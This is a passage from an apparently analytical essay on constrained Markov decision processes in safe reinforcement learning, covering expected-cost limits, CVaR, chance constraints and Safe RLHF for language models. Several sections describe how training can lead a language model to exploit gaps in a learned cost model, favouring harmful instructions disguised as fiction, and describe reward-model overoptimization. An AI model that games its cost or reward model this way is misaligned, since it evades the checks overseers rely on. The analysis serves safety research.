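| Achiam and colleagues | Definition of the CMDP; a reference for its theory | Bounds on the effect of changing a policy; duality for each small step |
| Ray and colleagues | Definition of the permitted policies | Systems safety; adaptive multipliers |
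| Roy and colleagues | Definition; the result that randomised stationary policies are enough and non-randomised ones may not be | Saddle-point methods dating from 1958 |
| Szepesvári | Need for randomisation; sufficiency of stationary policies; linear program | Feinberg's hardness result; a theorem by Danskin on changing multipliers |

Achiam and colleagues rely on the older theory when they restrict their search to stationary policies. They say this is justified "under mild technical conditions" and cite Altman for a thorough review. They mention that linear programming solves small CMDPs with known probabilities, but their method does not use it. Their new bound extends work on unconstrained reinforcement learning by Kakade and Langford and by Schulman and colleagues. Slater's condition, which also appears in CMDP theory, is applied in their appendix to the small optimisation problem within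 each step rather than to the whole CMDP.

Ray and colleagues take even less from the book. They call the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies are acceptable, and cite the book for it. Their bibliography mistakenly lists the book with a journal's serial number and an article identifier, as does the 2017 bibliography. The entry presumably passed from one paper to the other through Achiam, who co-wrote both. The shared mistake is consistent with the book having become a standard citation, though it doesn't show whether anyone had read it.

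Szepesvári's essay depends most on Altman's book, which he credits with three of the five results he lists. Roy and colleagues also calculate with the older mathematics, using occupation measures to convert limits into frequencies.

The documents show that researchers inherited the definition and a few existence results. The two founding papers do not directly support the stronger claim that researchers came to think of harm as a budget because network engineers had thought of lost packets that way. The papers' motivating examples are factory robots, vehicles, power grids and medical advice, and Ray and colleagues look to safety engineering for a precedent.

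Other explanations fit the evidence at least as well. Simulators produce cost signals with almost no effort. A hazard in Safety Gym has the four properties of a lost cell by construction, since the designer defines it in advance, the program detects it at once, steps inside it can be added up, and a few of them are acceptable. Researchers who test their algorithms in simulators would have been drawn to costs of this kind whatever engineers had done in the 1980s.

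Expected totals also suit learning algorithms, because methods built for rewards carry over to costs. Achiam and colleagues prove their bound for rewards, and the version for costs follows immediately because the theorem doesn't depend on the numbers being rewards. A limit on the worst single moment would have needed a different argument. This convenience explains the form of the constraint better than the book's origins do, although the two are related, since Altman's theory also uses expected totals and averages because they are linear in the shares of time spent in each state-action pair.

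Control theory and safety engineering explain why there are constraints at all, but not why they take this form. Keeping a system away from hazards suggests a rule that holds at every moment. Ray and colleagues mention several approaches closer to that idea, including separate constraints for each state and analysis of which states a system can reach, but they chose to limit the expected total cost in their experiments. Geibel and Wysotzki had also arrived at an expected cost, starting from the probability of an accident rather than from networks.

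Altman's book probably mattered most by making the CMDP an easy choice. Achiam and colleagues could introduce it in a paragraph as "standard and well-studied", without defending the definition or proving that good policies exist. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because a second reward with a limit on it takes one line to write, and someone would surely have thought of it without the book.

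### Present standing

The formulation is still dominant in safe reinforcement learning, though no count of papers shows by how much. Kushwaha and colleagues' conclusion that it is prevalent is weak evidence, because a survey with constrained MDPs in its title was bound to find many. Wachi and colleagues' similar conclusion is more persuasive, because they compared seven kinds of constraint.

New methods still start from it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as an algorithm for solving CMDPs and builds its updates from the same kind of surrogates and trust region. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to a method that developers use for language models. It cites Roy and colleagues' work on game characters, along with work on safer chatbots and on robots that act on images and written instructions. A reading list on rewards in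 University of Edinburgh course slides covers constrained MDPs and includes Szepesvári's essay.

Although the CMDP is the usual formalism for safe reinforcement learning, it is not the usual way to think about AI safety. Ray and colleagues observed in 2019 that many researchers concerned with advanced AI did not regard constraints as a key part of safety and preferred to learn objectives from human judgements.

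*GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym, the 2019 benchmark, and adds more tasks and algorithms. But later benchmarks have not adopted all of Safety Gym's ways of measuring safety. Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to report the average cost over all of training, because every unsafe step counts when a robot learns in the real world. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks compare algorithms only by the return and cost of the final policy. An algorithm can then score well even if its robot crossed many hazards during training.

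## What a limit on average cost permits

When the cost is harm, two of the four properties that make a lost cell easy to budget for are doubtful: that occurrences can be added up, and that some of them are tolerable. Suppose an operator must keep the expected cost of an episode at or below 25, the budget in the Safety Gym experiments, and can choose between two policies. One has a cost of 20 in every episode, while the other has a cost of 20,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 20 and so meet the limit, and if they earn the same reward, they are equally good solutions to the linear program.

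### One disaster in a thousand episodes

If the cost counts delayed packets, treating the two policies alike makes sense. Over a million episodes, the first policy delays 20 million packets. The second has about 1,000 bad episodes, typically plus or minus 32, so its total is usually within about 3% of 20 million. After each bad episode, the buffers empty and service returns to normal. A customer affected by a bad episode also makes many calls on good days.

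The harm from injuries depends on how many people are injured at once, as well as on the total. A thousand accidents that injure 20 people each and a single accident that injures 20,000 have the same total, but more of the injured would die in the single accident because a hospital that can treat 20 people cannot treat 20,000. A modeller can account for this by making the cost rise faster than the number of injuries, provided that all the injuries happen in one step. If they build up over many steps, the cost of each new injury depends on how many came before, so the modeller has to add that number to the state.

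A budget of 25 lets an event of cost c happen with probability up to 25/c per episode, so a disaster that costs 20,000 may happen once in 800 episodes. Raising its cost to 25 million lowers this to once in a million, which might be acceptable, but the smaller costs in the same sum then hardly matter. Giving the disaster its own cost signal and budget, as Geibel and Wysotzki did with error states, is cleaner.

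Averaging also assumes that there will be more episodes. An operator who runs one plant under the second policy has a 61% chance of getting through the first 500 episodes at no cost. If the disaster then destroys the plant, no cost-free episodes follow to offset its cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which takes its definition of safety from Altman, states that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays within the budget.

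### Haviv's objection

A limit on average cost can also allow an action when it is planned but rule it out when the time comes to take it. Suppose expected cost may not exceed 1, and a controller reaches branch A or branch B, each with probability 1/2. Branch A offers a profitable action that costs 2, while branch B offers no profit and costs nothing. Before the branch is known, a plan to take the action at A has an expected cost of 1, which meets the limit. Once the controller reaches A, the expected cost is 2, which exceeds it.

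At the start, the plan "take the action if you reach A" has an expected cost of ½ × 2 = 1. The limit of 1 allows this plan, and it is the most profitable one. Once the controller is in A, the same plan is certain to cost 2. A controller that started in A with a limit of 1 could take the action only half the time. The right decision in A therefore depends on whether the controller started there or arrived by chance.

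A limit on average cost can conflict with *Bellman's principle*, the basis of dynamic programming, under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from every state the plan can reach. Haviv raised the problem in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), for systems that can settle in more than one place. In his example, the limit is too strict. With probability 1/2, the system enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the controller does. Otherwise it reaches a state y with two actions. Action b earns $20 per period and leads to bad states 10% of the time, while action a earns only $10. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. Choosing b would make it ½ × (20% + 10%) = 15%, so the controller has to choose a. A controller that started at y could choose b, since 10% is below the limit.

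In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011), Chong, Miller and Adaska reply that the limit applies to the whole plan, and that the plan remains optimal at y if the limit there is adjusted. Half of all runs exceed 12.5% by 7.5 points, so the other half must stay 7.5 points below it, at 5%. In the two-branch example, runs that reach B leave their budget of 1 unused, so runs that reach A may use 2. Chen and Blankenship built such adjustments into dynamic programming in *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* (2004). In their method, the controller chooses an action and, for each possible next state, a new budget. One of their worked examples is the maintenance of an error-prone two-state system, much like the repair machine.

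Whether the reply is convincing depends on who bears the cost. A company with 1,000 such controllers incurs an average cost of about 1 per controller, so it has kept to its limit. But the people affected by a controller in branch A bear a cost of 2, which isn't reduced by the fact that branch B would have been harmless.

Chong and colleagues themselves give a case in which the adjusted limit is hard to defend. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below one in eleven, the optimal plan after a win is to squander the money, because ruin in such an unlikely future barely changes the average. With a 1% chance of winning, their formula would allow the winner to be broke 1,020% of the time, so the limit would rule nothing out. The same arithmetic applies to the policy with the rare disaster. If one branch has a probability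 of 1 in 1,000 and every other branch has zero cost, an expected budget of 25 allows a cost of 25,000 on that branch.

Haviv proposes a *sample-path constraint*, which requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one. This would stop lottery winners from squandering their money. But he acknowledged that no policy meets such a limit in his example, because half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences that the controller's decisions can affect, which would let the controller choose b at y. This is a fair way to judge the controller, but it doesn't limit the total time spent in bad states.

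Operations researchers had studied sample-path limits before Haviv. Ross and Varadarajan's 1989 *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* found them equivalent to expected limits for some classes of system and different in many others. Their later *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* showed that if any policy meets such a limit, some stationary policy comes arbitrarily close to the best result.

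The distinction rarely matters for an ordinary queue under a stationary policy, because almost every run has the same long-run average. *Deterministic optimal policies for Markov control processes with pathwise constraints* (2012) proves that, under suitable conditions, the two problems have the same optimal randomised stationary policies. However, a sample-path limit would rule out the repair operator's single toss on the first day, which leaves some machines permanently worn.

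A sample-path limit on long-run average cost still permits a single accident. If a run has one accident that costs 20,000 and no costs afterwards, its long-run average is zero. An irreversible event counts towards the limit only if the model records its effects as a cost in every later period, or if the limit applies to total cost instead.

### Limits on the probability of a bad episode

Piunovskiy's *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (2006) lists four ways to limit a total cost: by its expected value, its value on almost every run, the probability that it exceeds a threshold, or its variance. Most of the literature he surveys, including Altman's book, deals with expected value, where the main tool is linear programming, though Altman's introduction has a section on other types of CMDP. Researchers in machine learning therefore already had alternatives to a limit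 on expected cost, including Derman's failure limits.

Here is how several limits treat the two policies:

| Limit per episode | Costs 20 every time | Costs 20,000 once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 25 | 20, meets it | 20, meets it |
| Cost above 25 in at most 1% of episodes | 0%, meets it | 0.1%, meets it |
| Mean of the worst 10% at most 25 | 20, meets it | 200, breaks it |
| Cost never above 25 | Meets it | Breaks it |
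| No cost in any step | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The second row is a *chance constraint*. It excludes the rare disaster only if the permitted share of bad episodes is below 0.1%, and it ignores how bad they are, so a disaster costing 20 million would be treated the same way. It also gives the controller no reason to limit further costs once an episode has gone over budget, because the episode counts only once however far over it goes.

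The period a limit covers also matters. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes limits that apply at one stage from limits on a whole mission, such as a drive. As in the example of the chemical plant, a small risk at every step can become a large one over the whole run. In papers on learning, the limit itself may hold only with some probability. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that the limit on expected cost holds "with probability at least 1 − 2δ", but individual runs may exceed the budget with probability greater than 2δ.

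To satisfy a chance constraint on total cost, the controller must track the cost accumulated so far. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on a summary of the run so far as well as on the current state. With the running total in the state, the controller can record a cost of 1 for any episode that exceeded the limit, as Geibel and Wysotzki did for error states. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) enlarges the state this way to turn its problem into an ordinary CMDP.

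Tracking the total cost so far makes the model larger. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 25, each state becomes 27 states, one for each total from 0 to 25 and one for anything higher. With costs recorded to three decimal places, the number of states would be multiplied by about 25,000.

An approximation that leaves the state unchanged takes less computation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total over T + 1 steps to be at most zero. Without discounting, this caps the expected number of unsafe steps at δ, so the probability of having any unsafe step is also at most δ. The cap is stricter than necessary. If 1% of episodes are unsafe and each of those contains 50 unsafe steps, the probability is 0.01 but the expected number is 0.5, so the policy meets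 a limit of δ = 0.01 on the probability but violates the cap.

### The average of the worst episodes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%. Unlike a chance constraint, it depends on how costly those episodes are. For the policy with the rare disaster, the worst 10% contains one episode with a cost of 20,000 for every 99 with a cost of zero, so the CVaR is 200.

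But CVaR is still an average, so a limit on it would allow the same disaster once in 8,000 episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the fact that CVaR can't exceed the mean cost divided by the chosen fraction. A mean budget of 2.5 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 for the worst tenth of episodes. That budget would also forbid the policy that costs 20 every time, which a CVaR limit of 25 allows.

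CVaR is useful only when the cost can vary in severity. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies it to a robot's speed, where the worst moments differ in severity. In the paper's navigation tasks, the cost is always 0 or 1, so a limit on the worst steps is equivalent to a stricter limit on the average. For example, if the worst 10% of steps may have a mean cost of at most 0.5, at most 5% of all steps may be unsafe.

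An exact calculation again requires the running total C. By a formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, the CVaR of the worst fraction α is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α.

For a fixed t, the second term is an expected cost that the controller can charge at the end of the episode. The engineer then solves an enlarged CMDP and searches over t. Limiting the variance is less convenient, since variance contains the square of an expected value. A variance limit also counts unusually low-cost episodes against a policy, because they increase the variance just as high-cost ones do.

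### Limits with no exceptions

Piunovskiy focuses on the *almost-sure* limit, which requires the total cost to stay within a bound with probability one. He adds the accumulated cost to the state and assigns an infinite loss to any policy that exceeds the bound. Ordinary dynamic programming then finds the best policy, without multipliers or randomisation.

His example is a server that is either free or busy and can work faster at an extra cost. The aim is to lose few customers. If the budget covers three periods of fast service, the best policy is to use them in the first three periods when the server is busy. Such a limit suits this kind of resource because the controller decides how much to spend in each period. But harm often depends on chance, and Piunovskiy notes that almost-sure limits frequently leave no feasible policy.

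Even when some policy meets the limit, finding the best one can be hard. Suppose a controller must take or leave each of a series of items, each with a reward and a cost. If the total cost must never exceed the budget, this is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If only the expected total cost is limited, the controller can take, with a suitable probability, the last item that doesn't quite fit. The problem is then a linear program, which is easy to solve.

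McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the hardness applies to chance and almost-sure limits even when the controller may randomise. He gives an efficient algorithm for both that matches the best possible reward but may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount ε. He says no efficient approximation for chance constraints was known for over a decade. His method also covers *anytime* limits, which apply to the running total throughout the episode. These differ from almost-sure limits when a cost can be negative, as when a car refuels on the way. Its fuel use minus the fuel added may be less than its tank holds, yet it may still run out before reaching the filling station.

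A limit on the cost of each state or step does not directly limit the total. A limit of 1 per step allows an episode of 1,000 steps to cost 1,000. A limit of zero suits collisions with people but would also forbid brushing against a vase. In a small, known system, such limits take little computation to enforce. The engineer deletes every forbidden action, then every action that might lead to a state with no permitted action left, and repeats the second step until nothing changes. A car that needs 20 metres to stop from full speed is therefore forbidden to drive at full speed within 20 metres of a wall. In a large or unknown system, the program has to learn which states allow it to keep avoiding forbidden actions, and it can be wrong.

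A designer can combine different kinds of limits in one system. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) enforces high-priority constraints at all times and gives lower-priority ones a budget for violations. An extra state variable records how long the system has been in violation.

### Stricter limits in experiments

A learning program may fail to find a policy that meets a stricter limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained simulated robots on Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark with tasks similar to Safety Gym's, and recorded each final policy's cost over 100 episodes. The budget was again 25 per 1,000 steps, and they also compared the average cost of the ten worst episodes with it.

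In the first comparison, five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks had average costs of 110 to 455 in their worst episodes. The paper's title describes only some of these results, since eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average. Only CPO on the easiest task stayed within it, with a mean cost of 19, though it averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. It earned a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

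Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint. One added the remaining budget to the state, as Piunovskiy had done. Another learned to predict which states were still safe. The other two used the worst episodes to set the multiplier, and one of them also predicted the worst costs for each state and action. All four failed the same way on the easiest navigation task. As the penalty on cost increased, the robots stopped earning reward, but the worst episodes still cost about 130 or more on average.

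Results were better on four running and walking tasks, where the cost was 1 whenever the robot moved too fast. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, which penalises predicted worst-case cost, kept the worst-tenth average within the budget in every run of three tasks and in four of five runs of the fourth. A version that penalised the mean predicted cost also succeeded on the two tasks where they tested it. Ordinary multiplier methods with a lower budget succeeded too, though only in single runs. Limiting the average more tightly was therefore sometimes enough to keep the worst-tenth average within the budget.

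Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when a robot can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. With their method, every recorded episode of one running robot was safe, but just 7% were safe in a navigation task with buttons. They caution that some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result, because all the successes were in running and walking and all the failures were in navigation.

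Strict limits can also work poorly for some kinds of cost. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots had to reach a goal at low cumulative cost. Methods with almost-sure or CVaR limits work well when only a few dangerous states incur a cost. When every state incurred one, these methods made the robots so cautious that, under some methods, they rarely reached the goal.

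On a box-pushing task, Tetteh and Fleming's method had a mean cost of 20 and an average cost of 204 in the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR). These figures are almost the same as those of the hypothetical policy with one disaster in 1,000 episodes. Their test could detect the problem because costly episodes were common enough to appear among its 100 episodes. The hypothetical policy would have a 90% chance of incurring no cost in the same test, and its measured CVaR would then be zero.

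## When the cost must be judged by people

A simulator can count the steps a robot spends inside a hazard, but there is no such count for the harm done by a chatbot's answer. This harm may also lack the other two properties of a lost cell, which somebody defined before control began and which the network could observe soon after it happened. Language models made the problem much harder to avoid, though engineers had already met a mild form of it in perceived call quality, which they predicted with models fitted to listeners' ratings.

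### Separate questions about help and harm

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the model to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a second neural network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

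Text generation, treated as an MDP, is the reverse of a network problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition just adds that token to the text, so there are no transition probabilities to estimate. But the cost function, which network engineers could write down in advance, has to be learned from data.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. With only one ranking, a worker has to decide privately how much each matters. They give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Before ranking the answers, the workers labelled each one safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which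 include hate speech, theft, self-harm and animal abuse.

Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* to the judgements of harm. They took their definition of a CMDP from Altman's book. They believed they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

### Giving the cost a zero

The rankings alone can't support a limit. Under the usual *Bradley–Terry* model of comparisons, the probability that people judge answer A more harmful than answer B depends only on the difference between their costs:

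P(A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C(A) − C(B)))).

A difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 5 to every cost leaves the differences and predictions unchanged, so the rankings can't be used to tell a cost of −3 from a cost of 2, and a limit of zero would have no particular meaning.

The safe and unsafe labels set the missing zero point of the cost scale. Dai and colleagues assign a cost of zero to an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. They treat an "unsafe" label as meaning that the answer is more harmful than this imaginary one, and a "safe" label as meaning that it is less harmful. The probability that an answer with cost C is labelled "unsafe" is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−C)), which is 88% at a cost of 2 and 4.7% at a cost of −3.

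Their first formulation required a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost, which is the form of constraint that Altman's theory handles.

The substitution matters more here than in a network because the cost can be negative. A very safe answer can offset a harmful one in this average, whereas delivering one packet well can't make up for dropping another. Suppose the average may not exceed −3. If every answer has a cost of −3, about 5% are expected to be labeled "unsafe". If a tenth of the answers have a cost of 6 and the rest have −4, the average is still −3, but the expected share labeled "unsafe" is about 12%.

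### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected answers from the latest model, had them labelled, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained the language model again with a multiplier that rose whenever the average cost was above the limit. The limit was zero in the first round and −3 in the other two. One early model suggested several murder weapons while refusing to name the ideal one. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tested the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the ones that worked to the training prompts.

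Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful. Some of the evaluation prompts were written for the 14 categories and the rest were attacks, so neither percentage is the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none gave as good a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness as the adjustable multiplier. Roy and colleagues had found much the same with game characters. Whether an adjustable multiplier is better than a fixed weight remains unsettled, since *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for the same constrained problem.

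### From harm to the budget

Safe RLHF fits a cost model to crowdworkers' labels of harm, then limits the average of the cost model's outputs. The labeling, the fitting and the averaging can each introduce errors.

Any harm from a text depends on what a reader later does with it, so the worker's label is a prediction, unlike the record of a dropped packet. The 14 categories existed before training began, as the ATM Forum's definitions did before a connection opened, but applying the categories takes more judgment. For the category "controversial topics, politics", a worker has to decide when a discussion of politics becomes a risk.

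People often judge the same case differently. The workers agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time. If each judgement was a choice between two options and the workers erred independently, each worker would have been right about 79% of the time. Dai and colleagues had chosen these 70 workers from about 200 candidates and accepted a batch only if it agreed with their own checks at least 90% of the time. Two workers who each matched the researchers on 90% of two-way choices would match each other on at least 80%, so the researchers probably approved some judgements where either answer was reasonable.

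The cost model then has to reproduce the labels. A version fitted to data from all three rounds picked the more harmful of two answers 70.44% of the time and correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe 85.83% of the time. That is accurate enough to help steer training, but measuring a small rate of harm still requires people. If the model were equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers, it would label about 16% of the final model's answers unsafe, whereas people labelled 2.45% of them unsafe.

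*BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier project that supplied the labelling scheme, used a fixed cost model to measure the effect of Safe RLHF, and the scores moved in the safer direction. This is weaker evidence than human labels, because exploiting errors in the cost model can also improve an answer's score.

In Safe RLHF, the definition of the cost also changed during training, unlike the definition of a lost cell. The third round's cost model was fitted partly to answers that the language model had learned to write in the first two rounds. Dai and colleagues did this deliberately, because a cost model fitted only to Alpaca's answers might be unreliable on answers from the models later trained from it.

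The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists further sources of error in such training, including reward models that cannot represent people's preferences or that overfit the training sample, and imperfect optimisation of the language model. It also raises the question of how well the judgements of paid contractors match what users want, and a better cost model would not remove any mismatch between them.

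### How training can raise the share of missed harm

A constructed example shows how a system can meet its limit on paper and break it in fact. Let the cost be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, with a limit of 2% on the average. The cost model recognises blatant harm but misses harm in disguise, such as dangerous instructions presented as a scene in a novel. It never marks a harmless answer as harmful. Here are the counts per 10,000 answers:

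| | Harmful, detected | Harmful, missed | Measured rate | True rate | Share of harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| After training, disguised harm unchanged | 150 | 100 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| After training, more disguised harm | 150 | 300 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 67% |

In the second row, training has removed most of the harm that the cost model could detect, so harm it could not detect makes up a larger share of what remains, even though the language model has learned no new ways to disguise harm. A developer who had measured the 10% miss rate before training might try to correct for it by dividing 1.5% by 0.9. The result, 1.7%, would still be within the limit.

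The third row can arise because the reward model favours answers that the cost penalises. A user who asks for dangerous instructions may receive a refusal, plain instructions or disguised instructions. The refusal scores badly for helpfulness and the plain instructions have a high cost, but the disguised instructions score well on both, so training will favour them. In an ATM network, a stray cell from another connection could mask a loss and cause a miscount, but controllers did not make these miscounts more frequent by learning to exploit them.

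Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect for rewards. Using people to measure it at every stage would have been expensive, so they used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on its preferences and optimised against those. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the learned score typically keeps rising, while the true score rises for a time and then often falls. Larger learned models and more data reduce the problem. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes the problem to uncertainty in the reward model and to training that moves the language model towards answers unlike those in the data, where the reward model predicts poorly.

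A constraint should put less of this pressure on a cost model than on a reward model. Once the average cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls and training pushes the cost down less strongly. Dai and colleagues saw this in their third round, when the model was already safe enough by their measure and training mostly preserved its harmlessness. But training still pushes for a higher helpfulness reward, and this favours the harmful answers that the cost model fails to catch.

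### A confidence bound on the wrong quantity

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with one link in this chain, the estimate of the average. A model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck and exceed it on others. Their method trains under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit and then tests the result on prompts held back for the purpose. For m test answers with mean cost c̄ and standard deviation s, the test computes the upper bound

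c̄ + t · s/√m,

where t depends on the desired confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

With 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. Suppose the limit is zero, the measured mean cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 test answers, the bound is −0.3 and the model passes. With 400, the bound is 0.14 and the model fails, although the mean is the same.

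Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns an unsafe model with at most the chosen probability, provided that the sample mean is normally distributed and the prompts in use resemble those in the test. They acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, which would weaken the guarantee. "Unsafe" means that the average of the learned cost is above the limit, so the third row of the table would pass even though the true rate is 4.5%. For 4,000 answers with a measured rate of 1.5%, the upper bound is about 1.75%, below the limit of 2%. More test answers would bring the bound closer to 1.5%.

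They ran 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10% and observed no failures. This is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%, so it supports the guarantee, but only narrowly. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject a bad model. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged their model's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

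Their cost model also leaves out the terms that Dai and colleagues added for the safe and unsafe labels. It uses only comparisons, which don't place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe. In one experiment they tried limits from 0 down to −12. It is hard to say how much harm any of these would allow, whereas a network's limit of 33 milliseconds has a meaning outside the model.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors, one that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average and another, SafeDPO, that uses supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as it generates text. All three methods can control the learned cost better, but whether they reduce harm still depends on the labels and the cost model.

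### Limits on how far to trust a score

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used a CMDP to address the unreliability of the measure itself. They set limits to keep training from pushing a score past the point where it stops being a good guide.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true objective was an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety, so no people judged the results. When they maximised either reward alone, the true objective rose and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point*. When they used both rewards, the best pair of proxy points differed from those found separately,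 because the rewards are correlated.

The constrained version keeps the language model as close as possible to its original form while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. In the most successful variant, each reward must equal its proxy point, so its multiplier can become negative and push the reward back down if it goes too high. This variant did better than ordinary training with fixed weights when both had the same number of preliminary runs for tuning. Its performance also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the proxy points 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

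*The Perfect Blend* supports the case for separate limits, arguing that no single stopping point suits several reward models that each have their own flaws. But finding each proxy point requires consulting the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues name this as a weakness of every approach they considered. They reduced the work with a search that adjusts the limits during a single run, though it still queries the true score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reimplemented their method with a single reward model based on a language model, and again located the proxy point with a gold model.

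The same idea could apply to a cost model. In the constructed example, developers could periodically ask people to label a sample and stop lowering the measured rate when the true rate stopped falling. The developers would need large samples for harms that are recognisable to people but rare.

### Constraints inferred from experts

Researchers can watch what careful people avoid instead of asking people to judge harm. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers unstated constraints from expert demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this approach. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from a description of the task and chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

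Suppose a warehouse has ten equally short routes between two points, and in 20 demonstrations drivers never use the two that pass a loading bay. If all ten were allowed and drivers chose at random, the chance of this would be about 1%. If those two are forbidden, each observed choice had probability 1/8 instead of 1/10, which makes the full set of demonstrations 87 times as probable. This is strong evidence of a rule about the loading bay.

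The same reasoning can lead to too many constraints. In almost half of all sets of 20 demonstrations, drivers would by chance leave at least one of the eight permitted routes unused, and forbidding that route would also make the data more probable. An inference method needs some penalty on extra constraints to avoid this. It also needs a correct task description, because a driver might avoid the bay only because it is slow.

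Anwar, Malik and colleagues extended the approach to large problems with unknown transition probabilities in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They report that the learned constraints transfer to new agents with different bodies or rewards. This supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a separate cost would carry over to new tasks, at least for constraints that experts visibly obey.

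With demonstrations, nobody has to describe harm in words or rate it, but the demonstrations reveal little about hazards that the experts never came near. They also show what experts avoid more clearly than how much harm, on average, anyone would accept, so a developer who wants a budget for harm still has to choose one.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the CMDP to such models in *SafeVLA*. Two of them, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, had also worked on Safe RLHF. The team deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour and then trained the robot's policy under constraints. On tasks where a robot had to move around and handle objects, the total cost of safety violations was 83.58% lower than with the best earlier method, and task success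 improved by 3.85%.

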